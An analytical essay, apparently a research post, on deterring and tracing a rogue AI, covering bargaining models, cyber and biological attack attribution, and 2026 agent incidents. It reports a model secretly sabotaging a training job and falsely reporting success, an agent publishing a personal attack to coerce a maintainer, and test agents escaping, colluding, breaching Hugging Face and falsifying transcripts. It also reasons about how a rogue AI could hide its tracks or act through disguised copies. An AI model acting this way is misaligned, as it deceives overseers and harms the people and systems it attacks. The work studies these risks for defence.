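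In one of the 2026 experiments, the risk of discovery shaped what a model did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team planned to train a model in a way that would suppress its internal representations of introspection. According to the files the agent could read, it had objected twice out of concern for that model's welfare, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages. In the run the researchers describe in detail, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. So it overwrote a file the training depended on with zeros, and the job ran normally but changed nothing that mattered. Gemini reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked pointed questions.

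Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another model classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in their 200 runs, but they sometimes interfered openly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20. With so few runs, Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The researchers warn against ranking the models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to some models more than others.

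Gemini responded to the risk of discovery by hiding, and a rogue AI might respond to a threat the same way. For example, the blackout AI might spend 5 more on covering its tracks, cutting the chance of tracing it from 0.5 to 0.04. Even an AI with 1,000 to lose would then expect to lose only 20 and gain 24, so it would attack. A threat works best when the target can't easily become harder to trace.

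The scenario is weaker evidence about punishment itself. The project lead told the agent that the restriction was not a punishment, and Gemini acted to avoid failure. The researchers also kept the scenario fixed. A direct test would offer a model a gain from misconduct and vary both the chance of getting caught and the penalty, to see whether misconduct falls as either rises. It would also need a version in which the model is penalized whether or not it misbehaves, to measure the value of assurance.

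Even a good test of this kind would be an imperfect guide to how a rogue AI would behave. Companies train their models to follow instructions and respect people's authority, so a model might back down after a warning out of trained obedience, without weighing the loss. A rogue AI has by definition stopped obeying. Tests can also mislead because the model may realize it is being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so there is no sign that suspicion restrained it, but the numbers are too small to settle much. The ability to reason about discovery probably does carry over to a rogue AI, since a more capable AI would have more of it.

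In one incident outside the laboratory, an autonomous agent also tried to coerce a person. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change the agent had offered. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The case was minor, but it shows that an agent can attempt coercion with only internet access.

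### Bargaining, territory and rights

If threats alone are unreliable, incumbents could try to make peace worth more to the AI. Goldstein starts from the standard bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute a fixed pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. Suppose the pot is 100 and a war would destroy 20. If both sides think the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40.

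The AI and people may disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it would win 60 per cent of the time and people put its chance at 10 per cent, the AI demands at least 48 and people demand at least 72. No split of 100 can satisfy both. With these costs, peaceful bargains disappear once the two estimates are more than 25 percentage points apart. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a wide gap. Test scores are poor evidence of who would win a conflict, no earlier conflict between AIs and people exists to learn from, and each side gains by bluffing. People may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools and see no reason to bargain.

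Some bargains would undermine themselves by changing the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use it, while an AI that people allow to improve itself becomes stronger and may want new terms. Goldstein expects sudden jumps in ability to make this worse, since neither side can adjust the terms gradually.

His proposal to give AIs territory, perhaps in Antarctica, is meant to create a visible boundary that both sides could respect. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing price lists in advance. People might announce, for example, which computer cluster an AI would lose for each city it attacked. Both ideas would make threats clearer and easier to limit. They suit an AI that wants to settle in one place, or a group of AIs that already owns large computers. But the blackout AI owns no cluster to list, and it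 could accept a territory and still attack through copies hidden elsewhere.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights. In their model, people and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

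A first option is to give AIs a right not to be deleted, which would be a form of assurance. People would still make AIs work for them but would treat them somewhat better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, or more than 4,000 in total. The promise would also be hard to believe, since people would gain by breaking it later.

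Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Trade benefits both sides, and a long series of small deals can become worth more than anything either could seize. Courts could also take an AI's property in measured amounts or bar it from certain business, much as a lawyer can lose a licence. These would be the graded penalties that marginal deterrence requires.

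Salib and Goldstein say their model's payoffs are assumptions, and trade does not rule out war. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to be caught trading while the other prepares to strike. Property could also help an AI grow so powerful that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their rights only if they did not improve themselves without oversight or buy weapons or political influence. Such rules could restrain an AI that values its legal business, but an AI already running on stolen machines would have no legal business to lose until it came out of hiding.

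### Paying an AI to hold back

Redwood Research proposes narrower deals with individual AIs. A company would offer to pay a misaligned model to admit that it is misaligned, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. A foundation would hold the money and spend it on the AI's behalf, keeping much of it in reserve until people could check whether the AI had kept its word. The plan is for models still inside a company. *A taxonomy of barriers* mentions a sanctuary for escaped AIs that would rather retire on an allowance than fight, which is closer to the blackout case.

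An allowance could strengthen deterrence as well as replace it. The blackout AI with 40 to lose expects to lose 10 by attacking and gain 29, so its expected loss is 19 less than its gain. Incumbents could also give it an allowance of computing power that ends if they trace an attack to it. Ending the allowance takes no raid and harms no bystanders, so they would almost certainly do it. With an even chance of tracing the attack, an allowance that the AI values at 38 would add 19 to its expected loss, making it equal to the gain.

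The AI may doubt that the allowance will last. It can't sue if payments stop, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people could take back money held in an account they opened for it. If the AI sees only an even chance that incumbents would keep their word, the allowance has to be worth 76. The post suggests quick payments that people can't reverse. These would suit a one-off purchase, such as a confession that people can check at once, but they are less useful for deterrence because incumbents can't threaten to withhold money the AI already has. Regular small payments would be a compromise, since each would build trust and incumbents could still withhold the next.

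People can't fully trust the AI either. They can check whether a security hole is real, but they can't verify that an AI running on machines they haven't found is refraining from attacks. An AI with unlimited aims might accept payment and use it to prepare a larger attack. A single company also lacks the authority to promise that governments and rival companies will honour its deal.

Payment could also reward threats. If the blackout AI received an allowance because it had blacked out a region, other AIs would learn that they could get money by attacking. Incumbents could limit the offer to AIs that had never attacked, but a model inside a company might then escape to qualify. A fairer scheme would pay the most to a model that reports its own misalignment before escaping, less to one that escapes and then gives itself up, and nothing to one that has attacked.

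Any such rule depends on telling AIs apart. A rogue AI could collect an allowance through one copy and attack through another copy with a different identity. If this cut the chance of tracing the attack to the AI from 0.5 to 0.1, the allowance would have to be worth 270 instead of 38.

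## How covert cyber and biological attacks are traced, and how long it takes

The worked examples assumed a 50% chance of tracing an attack, which was a guess. Past investigations show what that chance depends on and how long tracing can take. Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. The culprits in the best-documented cases were governments, a religious commune and, according to the FBI, one army scientist. All of them had a physical location and activities outside the attack, but naming them still took from a few weeks to almost seven years.

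### From traces to a name

Investigators of a cyberattack seldom find a single clue that identifies the attacker. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), which draws partly on interviews with people who do this work, describes attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what the software did. Operational analysts work out what kind of attacker could have planned the attack and compare rival explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why.

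After the blackout, technical analysts would copy the disks of the substation computers before anyone cleaned them. They would recover the altered control software, list the internet addresses it had contacted, and compute a hash of each suspicious file, a short string that is always the same for identical files. Then they would search for matches with earlier intrusions.

Investigators find matches because attackers save effort by reusing servers and building new tools from old parts. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with a spying program called Duqu. The shared code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. A match on a tool that many hackers use would have been very weak evidence.

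Attackers' habits can also help identify them. According to a 2014 US indictment, five Chinese army officers set their servers to check for instructions during working hours in Shanghai and to stop at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language settings are easy to fake, though analysts still use both to support conclusions they have reached in other ways. Genuine mistakes are stronger evidence. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a request for technical help, which included an email address with his real name.

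Investigators can sometimes link a piece of code to an organisation through a single person. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started from the nickname "cpyy", which kept appearing in a series of break-ins. Registration records connected it to a man called Chen Ping. His online photo albums included pictures of an office, and the researcher used details in them to locate the building, the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

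The difficulty of an attack also narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet's developers needed obscure technical details about one type of centrifuge, and almost certainly needed some of those machines to test on. Few governments could have managed that, and probably no private group could have.

Investigators can rarely tell from code who ordered an attack, so they turn to motive and secret intelligence. In 1998 the United States discovered intrusions into its military and research networks, a case known as Moonlight Maze. Defence analysts added intercepted communications and human sources to the technical evidence, and searched old overhead images of suspect buildings for signs of new communications equipment. They needed these other sources to blame the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Rid and Buchanan expect states with strong intelligence agencies to attribute attacks better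 than even very capable companies, largely because of this need for intelligence.

Investigators tend to become less certain as they move from how an attack was carried out to why. They can establish from a log file how an intruder got in, but judging motive requires assumptions, and officials may lean towards the culprit they already expect. Rid and Buchanan give the hypothetical example of Saudi investigators who trace an attack to Saudi Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them.

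### Private confidence and public accusation

Governments usually know who carried out an attack, or think they do, before they say so publicly. The table gives the dates for four large attacks and for the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

| Attack | Attack or discovery | Official US attribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | Sony confirms attack, late November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | Under a month |
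| WannaCry | Attack, 12 May 2017 | 18 December 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months |
| NotPetya | Attack, 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 (Russian military) | 7½ months |
| Winter Olympics | Attack, 9 February 2018 | October 2020 (Russian military, in criminal charges) | 2 years 8 months |
| SolarWinds | Discovery, 12 December 2020 | 5 January 2021 ("likely Russian"), 15 April 2021 (Russian foreign intelligence) | 3½ weeks, then 4 months in all |

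The Sony hack was the quickest to be traced. *Sony Hacking* (Levine, Thomas and Cloherty, 2014) reported the FBI's accusation against North Korea the day it came out. The Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave the FBI's reasons. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in specific lines of code and in how it deleted data. It also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The FBI said it was withholding some evidence to protect sources.

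WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, accused North Korea in a newspaper article on 18 December 2017 (Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’*, 2017). When a reporter asked the next day why it had taken so long, Bossert answered that a wrong accusation would have done more damage than a quick one would have done good (White House, *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*, 2017). He said the hard part was finding out "who is operating the keyboard and on whose behalf."

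The National Security Agency had apparently reached its own conclusion much sooner. The press reported the agency's finding in June, within about seven weeks of the attack, and Britain publicly accused North Korea in October, according to The Hill, a Washington newspaper. So about six months of the delay came after at least one agency had reached a conclusion.

The US government formally blamed Russia for the SolarWinds attack about four months after its discovery and up to 27 months after the first break-in. Spies had hidden code in updates to a network management program that many government agencies and companies used. iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* dates the discovery to 12 December 2020, when the security company FireEye alerted SolarWinds, the program's maker. Within a month, US agencies called the attacker "likely Russian in origin" in CISA's *Joint Statement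 by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). In April, the White House formally accused Russia's foreign intelligence service, with high confidence, in *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). The intruders had been inside since September 2019 at the latest, and GAO (2022), the US government's audit office, puts the start as early as January 2019.

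Bureaucracy caused some of the delay. FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds* reported GAO's finding that agencies responding to SolarWinds shared information slowly, partly because they held it at different levels of classification.

A government would have reasons to act against a rogue AI without first convincing others. If its intelligence officers were sure which servers held the blackout AI, it could attack those servers without explaining itself. But many of the servers belong to companies and offices abroad, and the government would have to show some evidence to owners in a dozen countries to get them to wipe their machines. It would then face Bossert's problem, perhaps in a worse form, because anything it showed them would probably reach the AI too.

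Delay lowers *a*, the term in the deterrence condition for the chance that the victim traces the attack in time to act. If investigators would eventually identify the AI 80 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the time before it had moved to new machines, then *a* is 0.3. Seven months after an attack, a state would still have its embassies, capital city and economy, while an AI that doubled its copies every month would have 128 times as many copies.

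The table is also a best case. It leaves out attacks that nobody has traced and attacks that governments traced but never discussed. And at least the accusations over Sony and WannaCry relied on matches with an attacker's earlier work, which a first-time attacker would not have.

### The Olympic forgery

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled computers that supported the Games. The Press Herald reported that the attack disrupted the internet, broadcasts and the Olympics website, and left seats empty because many people could not print their tickets. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case entry from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, says that within days researchers had found features in the malware, which they named Olympic Destroyer, that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea.

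The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a group that analysts link to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden block of data, the Rich header, to most programs built with them. It lists the tools that produced the parts of the file. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in Securelist's *The devil’s in the Rich header* that the component that erased files had exactly the same Rich header as an earlier Lazarus file. If the header was genuine, both files had been built with the same set of tools.

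Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the file it was supposed to describe. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the late 1990s, but the file referred to a software library that did not exist then and began with start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. No ordinary build could have produced both, so the attackers must have copied the header from the Lazarus file.

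A second file supported this. Someone in France had uploaded another version of the eraser to a public malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. According to its timestamp, the attackers built it at 10:42, after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels at around 9:00 GMT. It lacked the other version's 60-minute delay before shutdown, and its Rich header appeared to be genuine. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Timestamps can be forged too, so this file is weaker evidence than the mismatch inside the first one.

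The researchers noticed the overlap with Lazarus on 13 February but found it "too good to be true" and held off accusing anyone. They published on 8 March. The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018) reported that one of them, Vitaly Kamluk, said attribution was becoming impossible.

That was too pessimistic for this case. Showing that the header was forged removed the main evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the forger, which took other evidence. On 25 February, about two weeks after the attack, SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) summarised a Washington Post story in which anonymous US officials blamed Russian military intelligence. In October 2020 the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of a unit that researchers call Sandworm.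 In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, Demers said that the attempt to frame North Korea had failed and credited outside researchers with tracing the attack to Sandworm.

False flags, attacks made to look like another party's work, reduce the value of even genuine clues. Suppose investigators start with a 10 per cent suspicion of North Korea, and that a Lazarus header would turn up in 80 per cent of North Korean attacks and 1 per cent of others. Finding the header raises their suspicion to about 90 per cent. If other attackers plant the header often enough that it turns up in 20 per cent of their attacks, finding it raises the suspicion only to about 31 per cent.

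The forgers were careless. A more patient group might have built the whole file with the old tools, which would have made the header genuine. The forgery was also exposed only because somebody checked a clue that already gave a satisfying answer.

### Noticing that an outbreak is an attack

Because outbreaks also occur naturally, investigators of a biological attack must also recognize that the outbreak is deliberate before they can trace it. They then identify the strain, connect it to a laboratory and connect the laboratory to a person.

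In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, came down with salmonella poisoning. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török et al., 1997) describes the investigation. Eight of the ten affected restaurants had salad bars, compared with three of the 28 other restaurants in the area. Investigators found no supplier, water source or food that all ten had in common. They considered sabotage but set it aside because they could see no motive, nobody had claimed responsibility and they knew of no precedent. Health officials thought infected kitchen staff had probably spread the bacteria.

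Some residents suspected the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru whose nearby commune was in a bitter dispute with the county. A congressman accused the commune in a speech in February 1985. The official view changed only that September, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former secretary, who had left for Europe. Police and FBI agents then searched the commune and found a salmonella culture in its medical laboratory. The Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, could not distinguish it from the outbreak strain.

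The commune had bought its bacteria from a commercial supplier. Its leaders had planned to make enough voters ill to swing the county election that November, and contaminating the salad bars was a trial run. Two of the leaders pleaded guilty and went to prison.

Health officials had the strain within days or weeks of the outbreak, but they could learn little from it until they had another sample to compare it with. They got one because the conspirators fell out and had not destroyed the culture.

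### From a strain to a flask to a person

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to US news organisations and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Officials initially suggested that the first patient, a photo editor in Florida, might have caught the disease naturally. The discovery of letters containing powder and threats made it clear that this was an attack.

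Geneticists quickly identified the anthrax in the 2001 letters as the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and then shared among laboratories. That ruled out most natural sources, but the FBI still had to consider every laboratory that held Ames, in the United States and abroad.

To narrow the source further, scientists grew spores from the letters and noticed that a few colonies looked different from the rest. They traced the odd colonies to particular mutations and developed tests for four of them. The FBI had meanwhile collected more than 1,000 samples of Ames from laboratories. Eight contained all four mutations, and according to the FBI all eight came from one flask, RMR-1029, at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, was in charge of the flask.

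This took years, and in the meantime the government pursued the wrong man, another scientist named Steven Hatfill. The attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest" in August 2002, and the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million in 2008. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department announced the following week, almost seven years after the first letters, that he had acted alone, and it closed the case in February 2010.

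The FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to assess the science. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) concluded that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask the FBI had identified as the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The review committee thought the FBI had not explored that possibility thoroughly enough. If the spores in the letters came from the flask, they had been through at least one more round of growth after leaving it.

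The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. Other people had access to the flask, so investigators relied on ordinary detective work to connect it to him, including evidence of his unusual late hours in the laboratory before each mailing. Laboratory evidence shortened the list of suspects, but investigators needed other evidence to name one, as in the cyber cases.

### Predicting the laboratory from the DNA

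Neither attacker had deliberately altered the bacteria's genes. Such alterations might carry traces of whoever made them, because genetic engineers can do the same job in many ways. They choose which standard parts to use, how to join them and which of several equivalent DNA sequences to use for a protein, and laboratories develop habits in making these choices. In genetic engineering attribution, researchers train a computer model on engineered DNA from known laboratories, then use it to predict the source of a new sequence.

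Most of this research uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a non-profit repository, stores tens of thousands of them and records who deposited each one. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on this collection. Its first guess was the correct laboratory 48 per cent of the time, and its top ten guesses included the correct one 70 per cent of the time.

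Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, raised the first figure to 70 per cent, using about 80,000 plasmids from more than 1,300 laboratories. A random guess would be right less than once in 1,000 tries. Their network processed the DNA as a series of common chunks, rather like syllables, together with simple facts about each plasmid, such as which antibiotic it gives resistance to. They also adjusted the model so that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right, with an average gap of 1.6 percentage points. When it gave a laboratory a 70 per cent probability, that laboratory was the right one about 70 per cent of the time. This makes the result more useful than a name alone, because an investigator can weigh the probability against fingerprints or travel records.

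A public competition followed the same year. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) reported in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* that the best entries identified the correct laboratory on the first guess about 80 per cent of the time and placed it in the top ten about 95 per cent of the time. Both scores were about ten percentage points higher than before. Combining the winning models improved the results a little more. The competition also scored how well models could rule laboratories out. This may be more useful in practice, because cutting 1,300 candidates to ten saves investigators a great deal of work, while a first guess that is wrong one time in five could put another innocent person under suspicion, as happened to Hatfill.

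These scores come from plasmids that their makers deposited openly, with no reason to disguise their style. An attacker could copy another laboratory's published parts, the biological equivalent of the forged header. The models can also identify only laboratories whose work is in their training data. If an amateur or a secret programme designed the plasmid, a model can at best classify the designer as unknown, and it may instead pick the known laboratory whose work looks most similar.

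The method is almost no use when the pathogen is unmodified. The Oregon salmonella was ordered from a catalogue, and the anthrax mutations arose by chance as the bacteria grew, so neither contained any design choices. For attacks like those, investigators still need a matching sample, purchase records or a witness.

AI design tools further complicate the tracing of biological attacks. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports that AI models trained on DNA wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past some of the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, until the software's makers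 updated it. Neither study tested attribution. But if a model chooses the sequence, any distinctive patterns in it are likely to come from the model rather than the designer, and everyone who uses that model would produce them. Investigators might then learn which tool the designer used, which would help somewhat if few people had it and very little if anyone could download it.

### What cheapness and covertness do to each step

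A covert attacker gains the most in the period before anyone is looking for one. That period lasted at least 15 months for the SolarWinds intruders and a year for the Oregon commune. A blackout gets immediate attention, but engineers might spend days treating it as an equipment fault. If each attack takes few resources, the attacker can exploit this delay more easily by launching many small ones. Rid and Buchanan observe that the damage an intrusion causes often determines how much effort goes into tracing it, so utilities might repair fifty brief local outages without anyone investigating them as attacks.

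Cheaper attacks make attribution harder mainly by adding suspects. Stuxnet was so difficult to carry out that analysts could begin with a handful of governments. If five attackers are equally likely to be responsible, being 90 per cent sure that one of them did it requires evidence 36 times as likely to appear if that attacker did it as if another did. With 5,000 equally likely attackers, the evidence must be about 45,000 times as likely. Few single clues are that strong, and clues that attackers can fake are much weaker.

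Analysts link attacks by matching the servers and code that attackers reuse to save time and money. An attacker that can write new code and open new accounts quickly and cheaply has less reason to reuse them, so it leaves fewer clues. However, Rid and Buchanan point out that covering tracks takes time and is rarely perfect, and that the effort can reveal how skilled an attacker is and how much it fears retaliation.

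A biological attacker can sometimes avoid being traced just by cleaning up. The police would have had nothing to match if the commune had sterilised its laboratory. The choice of strain also matters, because the FBI's samples would not have pointed to a particular source if the anthrax mailer had grown spores from a common strain with no distinctive mutations.

Secret intelligence and informers depend on people talking, and a cheap attack needs fewer people. The Oregon plot, which involved a group, was uncovered within a year, while the anthrax investigation, which ended with one suspect, took almost seven years. Future investigators may have to trace an attack by an AI that has no human accomplices to inform on it.

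Repeated attacks are easier to trace, which partly offsets these difficulties. The October 2020 charges covered two blackouts in Ukraine, in December 2015 and December 2016, along with NotPetya and the Olympics attack, and prosecutors alleged that the same officers had worked on several of them. Each attack gave analysts more code and habits to compare. An attacker that can strike with little effort is tempted to strike often, and unless it changes its methods every time, each attack gives investigators more evidence.

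## Tracing an attack run by AI agents

The investigators in those cases were looking for people. When AI agents (models that take actions on their own to complete a task) carry out an attack, investigators have to establish separately which model acted, who ran it (its operator), and whether anyone intended the attack.

Identifying the model behind an attack hardly narrows down who operated it, because anyone can download an open-weight model and millions of customers may use a commercial one. Identifying the operator may not establish intent, since the operator may be as surprised as the victim by what the agents did. If the model was running on its own, there is no operator to find.

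The answers also call for different responses. A government could demand that a developer withdraw a faulty model, prosecute a careless operator, or treat a deliberate attack by a state as an act of war, as RAND's players did when they blamed China.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models when some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

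Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. In hours rather than the usual days, the agents reconstructed the sequence of the attack, listed the login credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face was sure that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. It did not know which model was behind it, or even whether someone had tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or was running an open-weight one without restrictions.

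The operator didn't know either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI had been getting warnings for weeks, and its technical report on the incident lists several. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an earlier run of the same hacking test, and they advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

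On 19 July another alert, about unusual activity by accounts on OpenAI's research systems, started the investigation that traced the attack. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face about cancelling the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

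Some of these clues were stronger than others. The matching credentials alone proved little, because users had left some of the credentials the agents used on the open internet, where other thieves could have found them. The server name might have meant that OpenAI was another victim, which was partly true, since agents had also broken into its research systems. The storage account is harder to explain as coincidence, because two separate investigations had found an attacker storing files there. Together, the three clues and OpenAI's records of what its agents had been doing made any other explanation unlikely.

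The match came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, faster than any of the official attributions in the previous section. That was still slow compared with the attack, in which the agents went from one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

A rogue AI's victims could not count on even that speed, because the link came from the operator's own records. OpenAI had the agents' files, their messages to each other and transcripts of their reasoning. Without those records, Hugging Face would have traced much of the attack to bystanders. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and had used two of those accounts to relay traffic or store data. Hugging Face did have the server name, but would have had to ask OpenAI what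 it meant.

OpenAI could also end the attack once it had traced it, because the agents were running on its own computers. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. Investigators searching other people's machines in a dozen countries should expect to miss more than a company searching its own.

### Whether anyone intended it

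Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed." A company would say this even if it were false, but outsiders could check. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

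METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The accepted explanation of their motive changed within weeks, even though transcripts of their reasoning were available.

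METR also found that agents had falsified some of the records. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the intended way, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. The same trick would work on an investigator. METR also says that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

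The agents changed OpenAI's transcripts, but falsifying them would not have hidden this attack, because Hugging Face had its own log. A rogue AI running on machines it controls could rewrite or delete all of its own records. Investigators would then have only the logs of the victims and of the services it passed through, which rarely reveal a motive.

This also gives a state a new excuse. A government caught using AI agents for an attack could say that a test had gone wrong and refuse to let anyone read the transcripts. Hugging Face's log would have looked much the same if someone at OpenAI had ordered the break-in.

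### Agents that outsiders traced

OpenAI's agents had been active on other people's websites since May, and outsiders discovered much of this before OpenAI acknowledged it. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems responded by closing new registrations for four days. The packages were collecting information that anyone could read on British local government websites, which puzzled security companies. Investigators used to criminals and spies would not think that an agent was looking up public documents for a task.

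Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents, relying on the packages themselves without access to OpenAI's internal records. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". These details are weak evidence on their own, since anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have typed them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is more convinced by the way the packages worked. The packages fetched similar material and used similar tricks to a group of agents that had used a neglected German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The wiki activity became public only in September, so a forger in May would have had to discover it independently to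 copy it.

OpenAI was much better placed to make the connection. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that its employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group that includes Von Arx, had found the evidence. OpenAI had also confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

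Reuters also reported in September that the agents had probed Hugging Face itself two months before the break-in (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents had been looking for a way in, but saw no sign of a breach. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI's August report had described an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, but the researchers said the probing went further than that.

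Some agent activity still has no known operator. Wiedermann-Möller gave the published wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names the agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. He and other volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read the agents' posts, but for most of the sites they could not say who was running the agents.

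Third parties' logs also helped. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded the requests, which included the agents' queries to an FBI crime database and one user's access key.

Investigators could use the same methods on the blackout AI. Its habits of phrasing might link the substation break-ins to others, and each new site might have logs that the AI couldn't alter. But if the AI were an open-weight model, every other copy might have the same habits. The OpenAI agents were also easy to recognise partly because they weren't trying to hide their identity.

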